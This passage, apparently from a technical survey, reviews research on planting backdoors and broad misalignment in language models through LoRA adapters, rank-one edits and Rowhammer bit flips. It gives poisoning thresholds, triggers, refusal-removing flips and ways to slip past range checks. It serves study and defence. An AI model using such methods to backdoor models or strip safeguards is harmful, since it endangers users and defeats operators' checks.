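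GPT-6.1-sol had the highest average repair score, 0.571, on the nine of 13 tasks it attempted. When the target was a language model, no model's repair came close to one fitted with gradients. The scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run their software flagged for a possible rule violation, and no one had yet reviewed those runs.

Editors can do considerably better when they have examples to work from. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked language models to edit weaker models so that the weaker models would perform a task without examples in the prompt. The sparsest edits used nearly silent MLP neurons that became active in response to the prompt's format. The edited models were about as accurate as models that saw the examples in the prompt or were fine-tuned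 on them, usually with no change in perplexity.

Their accuracy fell when the wording of the prompt changed. A gate that responds only to a narrow range of inputs helps a backdoor with an exact trigger but hinders a behavior that has to work however a user words the request.

The studies in which language models designed backdoors targeted small models. The largest target had 3 billion weights, and each target only had to choose a label for a review, an article or an image. Zeng and colleagues edited models of up to 31 billion weights to produce whole commands, but they used a specialized method that people had developed over several months.

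## Low-rank adapters merged into the model

Most people who customize an open model train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter rather than rewriting neurons or calculating an update by formula. Training one takes a set of examples and standard software. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), public hubs now host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one into a base model after only a brief check.

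### Training two thin matrices

LoRA keeps the original weight matrix $W$ fixed during training and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses the rank $r$ before training. Gradient descent then adjusts the entries of $A$ and $B$ until the model does better on the examples. $B$ usually starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

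The matrix $A$ computes $r$ numbers from an input $x$, and $B$ turns them into a vector that the layer adds to its output. At rank one, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so the adapter adds $\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$. ROME's update has the same form, but LoRA learns both vectors from examples.

Training does not change the scaling factor $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 64, the product $BA$ is multiplied by 64 at rank 1 but only by 2 at rank 32. The numbers stored in two adapters are therefore not enough to tell which one changes the model more.

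*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that for any invertible matrix $M$, the pair $BM^{-1}$ and $MA$ has the same product as $B$ and $A$, so an individual row of a rank-8 adapter has no fixed meaning. At rank one, only the scale and sign of the two vectors are arbitrary, which is one reason researchers study rank-one adapters.

### What merging leaves in the file

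To merge an adapter, a program adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ and saves the sum in place of $W$. Suppose $b = (0.1, 0.2, -0.1)$, $a = (0.3, 0.1, -0.2)$ and the scaling factor is 2. The program then adds

$$2\,b\,a^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 & 0.02 & -0.04 \\ 0.12 & 0.04 & -0.08 \\ -0.06 & -0.02 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

Six trained numbers have changed all nine entries. The merged matrix has the same name and dimensions as the original, and the model runs in the same software at the same speed, without the adapter file. The new checkpoint doesn't have to record that the adapter existed. Someone with a reference checkpoint can subtract it from the new one to recover the product of the adapter's matrices, apart from rounding. Without a reference checkpoint, a scanner that works by reading those matrices can't be used.

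Merging hardly affects what the model does. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* generated answers with merged weights but calculated the training updates with the adapter separate, and the KL divergence between the two versions was negligible.

Harmless adapters change most of a model's weights too. An adapter that Wang and colleagues trained on clean news articles changed about 342 million of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights, or 69.16 percent. Roughly 136 million of the model's weights belong to its vocabulary table, which adapters usually leave unchanged. If this adapter left them unchanged, it changed about 95 percent of the rest. The number of changed weights therefore doesn't distinguish a backdoored adapter from an ordinary one.

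### A backdoor from a few dozen examples

Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as benign or as injections, which are attempts to slip unwanted instructions into another model's input. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added copies of some injection prompts to it. Each copy began with a citation of the same internet standard and was labeled "benign". A successful backdoor would make the model label any injection benign if it began with that citation.

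The adapters had rank 16 and covered the attention and MLP matrices in every layer. Lelle trained them for two sizes of Qwen 2.5, with three runs for each row below.

| Model size | Poisoned examples | Relative to the clean set (%) | Mean attack success (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 15 | 2.7 | 31.1 | 8.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 3.7 | 72.8 | 17.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 22 | 4.0 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
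| 1.5 billion | 23 | 4.2 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 billion | 5 | 0.9 | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 1.8 | 85.0 | 9.8 |
| 7 billion | 15 | 2.7 | 96.1 | 4.4 |

In the smaller model, ten poisoned examples had no effect in a single run, while 23 produced a fairly reliable backdoor. Average accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94.5 and 96.8 percent with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, compared with 95.7 percent for the unpoisoned adapter. The test set has only 116 prompts, so one changed answer moves accuracy by almost a percentage point, and the test could miss a small loss.

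Results varied most between runs when the backdoor was only partly reliable. With five poisoned examples, the three runs on the larger model ranged from 3.3 to 58.3 percent. Lelle attributes such differences to the choice of examples to poison, but the random seed also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the three causes. Because results vary this much, a single training run that produces no backdoor is weak evidence that the amount of poisoned data was too small to implant one.

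The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, but its wider matrices also give a rank-16 adapter more than twice as many trainable parameters, so the comparison varies both model size and adapter size. Lelle repeated the attack on Llama 3.2 1B, where two of three poisoned adapters worked about 90 percent of the time and the third only 30 percent. In the smaller Qwen model, with 25 poisoned examples, a different trigger made of common words worked 79.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 100 percent for the original trigger.

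The backdoor depended far more on the MLP layers than on attention. For 30 triggered prompts, Lelle replaced the outputs of selected matrices in a poisoned model with those from a clean one. Replacing the outputs of the MLP output matrices in four adjacent mid-to-late layers cut attack success from 73.3 to 3.3 percent, while replacing those of one set of attention matrices never brought it below 46.7 percent. Lelle tested only one poisoned adapter this way, but *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) found a similar pattern in adapters that improved reasoning. Those adapters also covered both MLP and attention matrices, and the MLP parts accounted for most of the improvement.

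### From one citation to many

The trained trigger cited an internet standard, called an RFC, by number and section. Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, and tested this by putting 42 different openings in front of the injection prompts.

| Opening of the prompt | 15 poisoned examples (%) | 20 (%) | 25 (%) | 50 (%) |
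|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained citation | 25 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 16 | 26 | 92 | 96 |
| Other RFCs, without a section number | 11 | 20 | 81 | 90 |
| Other technical authorities, with a section number | 8 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| A section number alone | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The adapter had mostly learned to respond to the token "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, citing nearly any RFC triggered the backdoor, but similar citations of other authorities triggered it only about one time in six. As the backdoor became more reliable, it became less specific to the trained citation. With 20 examples, other RFCs were about half as effective as the trained citation, and with 25 they were nearly as effective.

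Almost all of this is leakage, far more than the one-neuron edit to Llama-3.2-1B produced. One likely reason is that Lelle's poisoned examples contained nothing to distinguish the chosen RFC from any other, whereas the editor of the neuron could test its work and correct it.

Which token an adapter responds to also depends on the model. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on the same citation but responded to its first word, "per". Its backdoor worked in 90 percent of cases for openings that began with this word, including random phrases, and in 5 percent for other openings. "Per" is much more common than "RFC", so ordinary users would set off this backdoor by accident more often. With the trigger made of common words, the adapter learned to respond to a combination of several tokens. This backdoor still worked after some substitutions, but not with any other category of opening.

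### Broad misalignment from rank one

An adapter can also change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of open-ended questions unrelated to code.

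In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues obtained the effect with a rank-one adapter. They also provided more potent training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

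In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how the effect depends on rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters in every linear layer and used the same kind of test.

| Rank | Misaligned answers (%) | Coherent answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 79 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 86 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 92 | 1.4 |
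| 64 | 1.3 | 93 | 5.4 |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment and was among the least likely to produce the insecure code it was trained on. It also damaged the model most, making about a fifth of its answers incoherent. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced misaligned answers only about 0.3 percent of the time. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it strengthens a general tendency toward harmful answers that the model already has.

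This explanation may not apply widely. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such peak at rank one, and full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice produced about 22 percent misaligned answers. Adapters described as "rank one" can also differ in size. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with seven such matrices in each, so Drake and Eberstadt's smallest adapter makes 448 rank-one changes.

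A single low-rank adapter can sometimes be enough to teach a model a narrow habit. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) tested one rank-one adapter in the MLP output matrix of a single layer. On held-out tests, it did about as well as rank-32 adapters throughout the model, with a small gap on two harder tasks. One of the other tasks was writing insecure code, but these scores don't measure how far misalignment spread.

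### Why a disposition needs no trigger

The formula for a rank-one adapter helps explain why a broad disposition can be easier to produce than a triggered output. If $a \cdot x$ is about the same for nearly every input, the adapter adds roughly the same multiple of $b$ each time. Later layers can turn this shift into different sentences because the model can already write harmful medical advice and harmful career advice, and the adapter only has to make such answers more likely.

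Drake and Eberstadt tested part of this account without training. They took the direction that distinguished misaligned from aligned answers in one model and added it, as a single vector, to the residual stream of another model that shared only its pretraining. The effect was small. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added random directions. In a separate test, removing a model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent.

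A backdoor needs $a \cdot x$ to be large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. As with other rank-one edits, an input that partly resembles the trigger gets part of the change. The model has no link between an arbitrary phrase and the attacker's output, so training has to create one.

Even a broad disposition affects some questions more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the model's internal representations of test questions and training examples before any harmful training. The farther a question was from the examples, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average, although the content stayed the same.

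Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). But in the same model, the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Several directions may make a model broadly harmful, and the training data affects which one an adapter uses.

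Rao and colleagues also found that the results were sensitive to details of the data. In their first experiments, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against further harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the team matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues also found no reliable internal signal of the change. Turner and colleagues had associated the onset of misalignment with a sudden rotation of the adapter's vectors. Rao and colleagues saw a similar spike in rotation, but it didn't coincide with misaligned behavior. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* later found the rotation when training on harmless data as well.

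### Thirteen trained numbers

TinyLoRA, the method from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that trains only a short list of coefficients, changes each matrix as follows:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma\, Q\, V^\top, \qquad Q = c_1 P_1 + c_2 P_2 + \dots$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ and describe the directions in which $W$ already acts most strongly. The main experiments keep two of these directions. The $P_i$ are the fixed random matrices, and the $c_i$ are the trained coefficients. TinyLoRA can therefore only recombine a matrix's strongest existing directions.

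These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| all 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

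Thirteen numbers, stored in 26 bytes, produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 produced 87 percent. The gain on GSM8K, the paper's best-known result, is less certain. According to the text, training on that dataset raised the score from 76 to 91 percent, but the same untrained model is listed in the table at 88.2 percent, which would reduce the gain from 15 points to about 3. The table's scores for untrained and fully trained models come from another study, so differences in testing may explain the conflict. The harder tests are better evidence because their gains are too large to come from a few points of measurement error.

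The model probably already knew the mathematics rather than learning it from 13 numbers. The paper suggests that it needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores.

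### Rewards and worked examples

The training method made a large difference. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a worked solution token by token, while in reinforcement learning it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports the following scores on GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning (%) | Supervised training (%) |
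|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters. If the untrained model really scores 88.2 percent under the same conditions, supervised training with 13 parameters lowered its score.

The paper attributes the gap to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. A worked solution contains far more, including choices of wording that have nothing to do with the answer. Supervised training pushes the model to match all of it, which uses up the capacity of a small adapter.

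This is still a hypothesis, and the experiments cover only mathematics. If it is right, supervised training should be less of a handicap when the examples are short. Each of Lelle's poisoned examples taught a one-word label, which carries little information. A covert behavior that required long, specific text would presumably need a larger adapter.

### Where low rank falls short

Low-rank adapters do not always match full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), cited by Drake and Eberstadt, Biderman and colleagues trained models on code and mathematics. Models trained with standard adapters at low rank usually gained less of the new skill than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their old ones. That trade could suit someone planting a covert behavior, because a narrow behavior may need little capacity and the model has to keep its other abilities.

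Raising an adapter's rank does not make it equivalent to full fine-tuning. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment on insecure code, every adapter moved the model's internal vectors toward the misaligned direction, though less so at higher rank, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that adapters add strong new directions to a weight matrix, which full fine-tuning does not do.

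*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an effect that low-rank adapters failed to reproduce. The study trained models to explain their own behavior. After full fine-tuning, their explanations followed the behavior as it changed, even though the training examples described the original behavior. Among adapters with ranks from 32 to 256, only those of sufficiently high rank showed the effect. The low-rank adapters also changed the models' behavior less, but that did not fully explain the difference.

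Lelle found a limit for backdoors as well. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters averaged 52.8 percent attack success, while ranks 16 and 32 reached 100 percent. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was nearly the same at all three ranks. Rank 8 is probably not too small to hold this backdoor, since Liu and colleagues implanted a backdoor in SmolLM3-3B with a low-rank change to a single matrix, and Lelle's adapters changed 196 matrices. Short training on 25 poisoned examples may have failed to find a solution that a rank-8 adapter could represent.

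## Flipping single bits of stored weights

A single bit flip is the smallest possible edit by number of bits changed, but its effect depends on the weight's storage format and which bit flips.

### Sixteen-bit and eight-bit weights

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. In the 16-bit format called half precision, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, and ten hold the mantissa, which gives the number's digits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number $e$ and the mantissa bits spell $m$, the weight is

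$$w = \pm\left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right) \times 2^{\,e-15}$$

except at the very top and bottom of the range. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, use the example of a weight of −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Its stored exponent is 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the first of those five digits adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by 65,536.

| Bit flipped | New weight | In decimals |
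|---|---|---|
| none | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ | −0.109 |
| one mantissa bit | −1.875 × 2⁻⁴ | −0.117 |
| sign | 1.75 × 2⁻⁴ | 0.109 |
| lowest exponent bit | −1.75 × 2⁻⁵ | −0.055 |
| middle exponent bit | −1.75 × 2⁰ | −1.75 |
| highest exponent bit | −1.75 × 2¹² | −7,168 |

Many language models use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It covers a much wider range, so flipping the highest exponent bit of the same weight gives about −3.7 × 10³⁷. The same flip turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity.

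An 8-bit integer format has no exponent. In the version that Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) use in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, a program divides every weight in a matrix by a common scale and rounds the result to a whole number $q$ between −127 and 127. The scale is the size of the matrix's largest weight divided by 127. The eight bits then represent

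$$q = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

Flipping $b_7$ changes $q$ by 128, more than flipping any other bit does. Multiplied by the scale, this change is only slightly larger than the magnitude of the largest weight in the matrix. For example, if the largest weight is 1, a weight of −0.109 is stored as −14. Flipping its top bit gives 114, which represents 0.90.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) say in *TFL* that this limit makes 8-bit models more robust, so an attacker typically needs more flips. But their own experiments show almost no difference. They needed 13, 4 and 7 flips in the 8-bit versions of three models and 14, 3 and 7 in the bfloat16 versions. This is probably because they ruled out any flip that would take a weight outside its layer's normal range, which removes most of the advantage of floating-point flips.

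Flipping bits in the stored weights can break a model, change its behavior on every input, or make it give a chosen output on chosen inputs. Only the last resembles a backdoor, and most published results are of the first two kinds.

### Breaking the model

Flipping a single bit can ruin a large language model. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, one flip found with their earlier method, SBFA, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's scores to zero on tests of reading, mathematics and factual knowledge. *SilentStriker*, a 2025 paper, tries to make the failure less obvious by keeping the model's text fluent while its answers become wrong. After 50 such flips, Qwen3-8B scored between 3 and 11 percent on the same three tests. A user might not notice the damage for a while, but a routine benchmark would reveal it.

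Damage on this scale depends heavily on the bit and the model. Wang, Larson and colleagues used each of five existing methods for finding damaging bits to pick 64 bits in each of three models, then simulated the flips one at a time. With the AttentionBreaker method, 62 of the 64 flips in Mistral-7B cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test by at least half. None of the method's 64 flips in Gemma-2-2B cut accuracy by as much as a tenth, but another method, progressive bit search, found three that cut it by at least half.

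In Llama-2-7B, 63 of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips fell in the middle category, a loss of 10 to 50 percent of the model's accuracy. This category includes models reduced to random guessing. The unaltered model answers only 47.1 percent of the test's four-option questions correctly, so guessing, which gets about 25 percent right, would count as a 47 percent loss. Most of these flips probably did break the model, since 61 of the 64 raised its perplexity from about 8 to over 1,000.

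Some changes also barely affect accuracy. At least 14 of the flips that progressive bit search found in Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth but made it repeat a single answer for more than half of the questions.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that one flip in a model's weight file made it answer that "humans should be exterminated", and that flips chosen to cause harmful output did so in 91.2 percent of samples. But the models' average accuracy was 5.2 percent after these flips, compared with 57.3 percent after random flips. Models that inaccurate have lost nearly all their abilities, so these results belong with those for broken models, regardless of the text produced. Flips in the file's header or metadata reduced accuracy to zero, presumably because the software could no longer read the file properly.

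### Changing every answer

A few flips can also change one general behavior and leave most of the model's abilities in place. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token, and one row of the unembedding matrix determines that token's score. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) made models fail to stop writing by flipping bits only in that row.

Ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights were tested on 100 ordinary prompts each. Flipping one to four bits made 90 to 100 percent of the answers run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, a single flip raised the average length from 260 tokens to 2,048.

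The side effects should be small for a reason that the softmax formula makes clear. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on their own scores $s_i$ and $s_j$:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{\,s_i - s_j}$$

Given the same preceding text, changing the end token's row leaves every other token's score unchanged, so if "teal" was twice as likely as "blue" before the flip, it still is afterward. But once the model passes the point where it would have stopped, it produces text it would not otherwise have written. Yan, Li and colleagues found that in several cases the overlong answers revealed instructions the model was supposed to keep confidential. The behavior is also hard to hide, because every user gets answers several times the usual length.

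Ordinary users are less likely to notice when a model stops refusing harmful requests. Coalson and colleagues removed the habit of refusing from ten models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights by flipping 5 to 25 bits in each. They sent each model 159 harmful requests and had a classifier judge the answers. They compared their method with a simpler way of selecting flips that ignored side effects, and with a known method that removes the internal direction associated with refusal from the model's weights. These are the averages over the ten models.

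| Change | Weights changed | Harmful answers (%) | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Selected flips | 5 to 25 | 89.6 | −2.3 |
| Flips selected without regard to side effects | 2 to 25 | 67.3 | −15.5 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 0.7 to 23.4 billion | 79.8 | −0.2 |

The method that changed billions of weights did the least damage. Coalson and colleagues explain that when only a few weights change, each has to change by a disproportionate amount. About 95 percent of their flips were in the two highest exponent bits, where a flip changes a weight the most. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 1.3 percent of the requests before any flips, 62.9 percent after ten flips and 86.8 percent after 25.

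The models must already have been able to write the harmful answers before the flips, because choosing 25 bits in a model of this size conveys only about 100 bytes of information, far too little to hold those answers. Coalson and colleagues also measured the internal sign of refusal in one altered model and found it nearly as strong as before. They suggest that the flips may strengthen whatever makes the model respond, rather than erase refusal.

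A model that no longer refuses harmful requests still answers harmless questions normally. But this behavior needs no trigger, so an evaluator will find it by sending a few harmful requests.

### A chosen answer to a chosen question

Guo and colleagues came closer to a backdoor. They chose two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world, and looked for flips that made a model give a particular false answer to each. They succeeded in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, using 3 to 14 flips for both questions together.

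The number of flips depended on the false answer. In Qwen3-8B, they compared plausible answers with unrelated names, and obtained these results.

| Question | False answer | Flips | Mathematics (%) | Factual questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | William Henry Harrison | 1 | 84 | 49 |
| President | Sakiko | 8 | 68 | 33 |
| Mountain | Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 83 | 62 |
| Mountain | Mount Anon | 14 | 61 | 36 |
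| Both | Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 81 | 48 |
| Both | Sakiko and Anon | 32 | 60 | 32 |

A flip can raise the probability of an unlikely answer much more easily than it can create an association from nothing. Harrison was the ninth president, so his name was already a possible answer, and before the flip the model gave each token of it an average probability of about 0.06 percent. For "Sakiko", a Japanese first name, the figure was roughly 0.00002 percent.

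Guo and colleagues describe the effect on other tasks as small but list no scores for the unaltered models. In their table, the version that names the wrong mountain still answers 62 percent of factual questions correctly, so the original model probably did at least about that well. If so, the single flip that promotes Harrison lowered factual accuracy by around 13 points while barely affecting mathematics. A factual test would reveal a loss of that size, but might not reveal its cause.

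This result resembles a fact edit, like the one in PoisonGPT, more than a backdoor with a trigger word. Two questions also provide little evidence of how reliably the method works, and a test on the chosen wording does not show that the model would still give the false answer if the question were paraphrased.

Researchers have also begun to use bit flips to attack agents. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that methods designed for image classifiers do not work on agents, which go through several stages before they act, and introduces a method that does.

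### One-flip backdoors and their triggers

In image classifiers, one flip can implant a true backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, using classifiers with 32-bit weights on four image datasets. On average, the backdoors worked on 99.6 percent of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 percent. Earlier methods had needed roughly ten to a hundred flips. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, by Li and colleagues (2025), reports similar results for classifiers with integer weights, with 98.9 percent success and no loss of accuracy on average.

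The flip can change the weight only modestly. In an example from Li, Meng and colleagues, a weight in the last layer changes from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the neuron feeding that weight has an activity of 0.1, so its contribution to the chosen class rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which makes no difference. The trigger raises the activity to 10, and the contribution becomes 15. Much of the increase therefore comes from the trigger, which the researchers fitted to the weight after choosing it.

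No published study appears to have reproduced the one-flip backdoor in a language model that generates text. The nearest result is the single flip that makes Qwen3-8B name Harrison, but it affects one question, whereas a backdoor has to work in any prompt that contains the trigger. An attacker can slightly adjust thousands of pixels in an image trigger until one neuron responds strongly, but has to build a text trigger from whole tokens. A weight in a language model's last layer also affects a token's score at every position in every answer. These differences may explain why no such result has been published, though nobody has shown that they rule out a one-flip backdoor. Even for classifiers, *BridgeHammer*, a later paper on memory faults, says only that one flip can suffice "on some models".

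With more flips, triggers also work outside image classification. *TrojText*, published in 2023, gave text classifiers a backdoor that responds to sentence structure. In a BERT news classifier, the backdoor sent 98.35 percent of test sentences to the chosen class.

In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 68 flips to backdoor two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The trigger is an object in the robot's view. The flips change one neuron's input weights and one of its output weights, so that the neuron stays nearly inactive until the object appears, much like the gated neuron described earlier. The attack succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time, and success on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

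An object that closely resembled the trigger still set off the attack some of the time. In one test, the robot never completed its task when the trigger, a red mug, was in view. It succeeded 95.8 percent of the time with a green mug but only 82.9 percent with an orange one. The flipped bits were in modules that connect parts of the system, and they caused the task to fail rather than making the robot perform an action the attacker chose. The study therefore shows that bit flips can create a selective trigger in a large model, but not that they can make a language model write a chosen text.

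### Files and memory chips

All the edits in earlier sections also flip bits, but very many of them. Anyone who can write to a checkpoint file can change 25 bits or 25 billion with about the same effort, so they have little reason to limit the number. The comparison by Coalson and colleagues also suggests that a wider change can do less damage.

Researchers count flips because they usually have a different attacker in mind, one who cannot write to the file but can run a program on the same machine as the model. While a model is running, its weights are in memory chips that store each bit as an electric charge. Repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. Each additional flip takes this attacker a lot of work.

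Only certain cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip. Guo and colleagues found about 5.5 million bits they could flip on their test machine, while Coalson and colleagues found only ten in the parts of a graphics card's memory they examined. Early work often ignored this problem. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, a 2021 paper, implanted a backdoor in a classifier on real hardware and concluded that previous proposals had assumed unrealistic precision. *ROBBIN*, a 2026 paper, adds that the process can flip unintended bits, which may overwhelm the backdoor. It also notes that a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another.

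Attacks that need only a few bit flips are still feasible under favorable conditions. To stop five models from refusing harmful requests, Coalson and colleagues flipped 19 to 25 bits in each model on a real graphics card. The models then answered 69 to 91 percent of the requests. Their benchmark accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average, one point more than when the researchers could choose any bit. The researchers assumed that the attacker shared the card with the model and that error correction was off.

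A fault in memory leaves the file on disk unchanged, so a checksum of the file cannot reveal it. Reloading the model normally removes the fault, but Yan, Li and colleagues note that an operating system may keep a copy of a recently used file in memory. If the fault is in that copy, the next program to load the model gets the altered weights.

### Error-correcting memory and runtime checks

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores a few extra check bits with each block of data. A typical scheme corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but may miss three or more. ECC makes memory faults considerably harder to exploit, though Guo and colleagues cite experiments that bypassed it on real machines. They also describe newer DDR5 memory as harder to attack. The first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules, but later attacks flipped bits reliably.

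Li, Meng and colleagues say that ECC remains uncommon in consumer machines. On graphics cards, according to Coalson and colleagues, it can take up to 6 percent of the memory and slow the card by up to 10 percent, so operators often leave it off. ECC also does not protect against an edited checkpoint, because the memory calculates its check bits from whatever weights the program loads.

One simple way to check the weights while the model runs is to record the smallest and largest weight in each layer and clip any value outside that range to the nearest limit. When Coalson and colleagues tested this on three models, harmful answers fell from 87.2 to 9.6 percent, about the level of the unaltered models. But when they chose flips that kept each weight within the range, 70.2 percent of answers were harmful. Clipping also did little against BitHydra's overlong answers, which still reached the length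 limit at least 98 percent of the time in two models and 79 percent in a third. In an 8-bit model, a range check is almost useless because practically every possible flip gives a value within the range.

A stricter check computes a checksum of the weights in memory and compares it with a trusted value. In most models, generating one token for a single user already requires reading nearly all the weights, so a full check every few minutes should add little computation. However, Yan, Li and colleagues warn that methods that monitor a model continuously often add substantial overhead. A flip that occurs just after a check can affect every answer until the next check.

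## Why small changes suffice, and which behaviors they can carry

Flipping 25 bits can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and rewriting one neuron can make it misjudge reviews. Three explanations are commonly given for why such small changes are enough. Vectors with thousands of entries rarely overlap by chance, the model represents many properties of a text as single directions in the residual stream, and fine-tuning seems to need far fewer adjustable numbers than a model has weights. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, but none implies that small edits can produce every behavior.

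### Little overlap between random vectors

The overlap of two vectors of length one is their inner product. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the overlap averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the chance that the overlap exceeds 0.1 is less than one in ten billion.

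If a neuron's gate weights point along the vector for one context, that context scores 1 and a random one scores close to 0. The space also has room for many such detectors. Only 4,096 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but 100,000 random directions would contain, on average, fewer than one pair with an overlap above 0.1.

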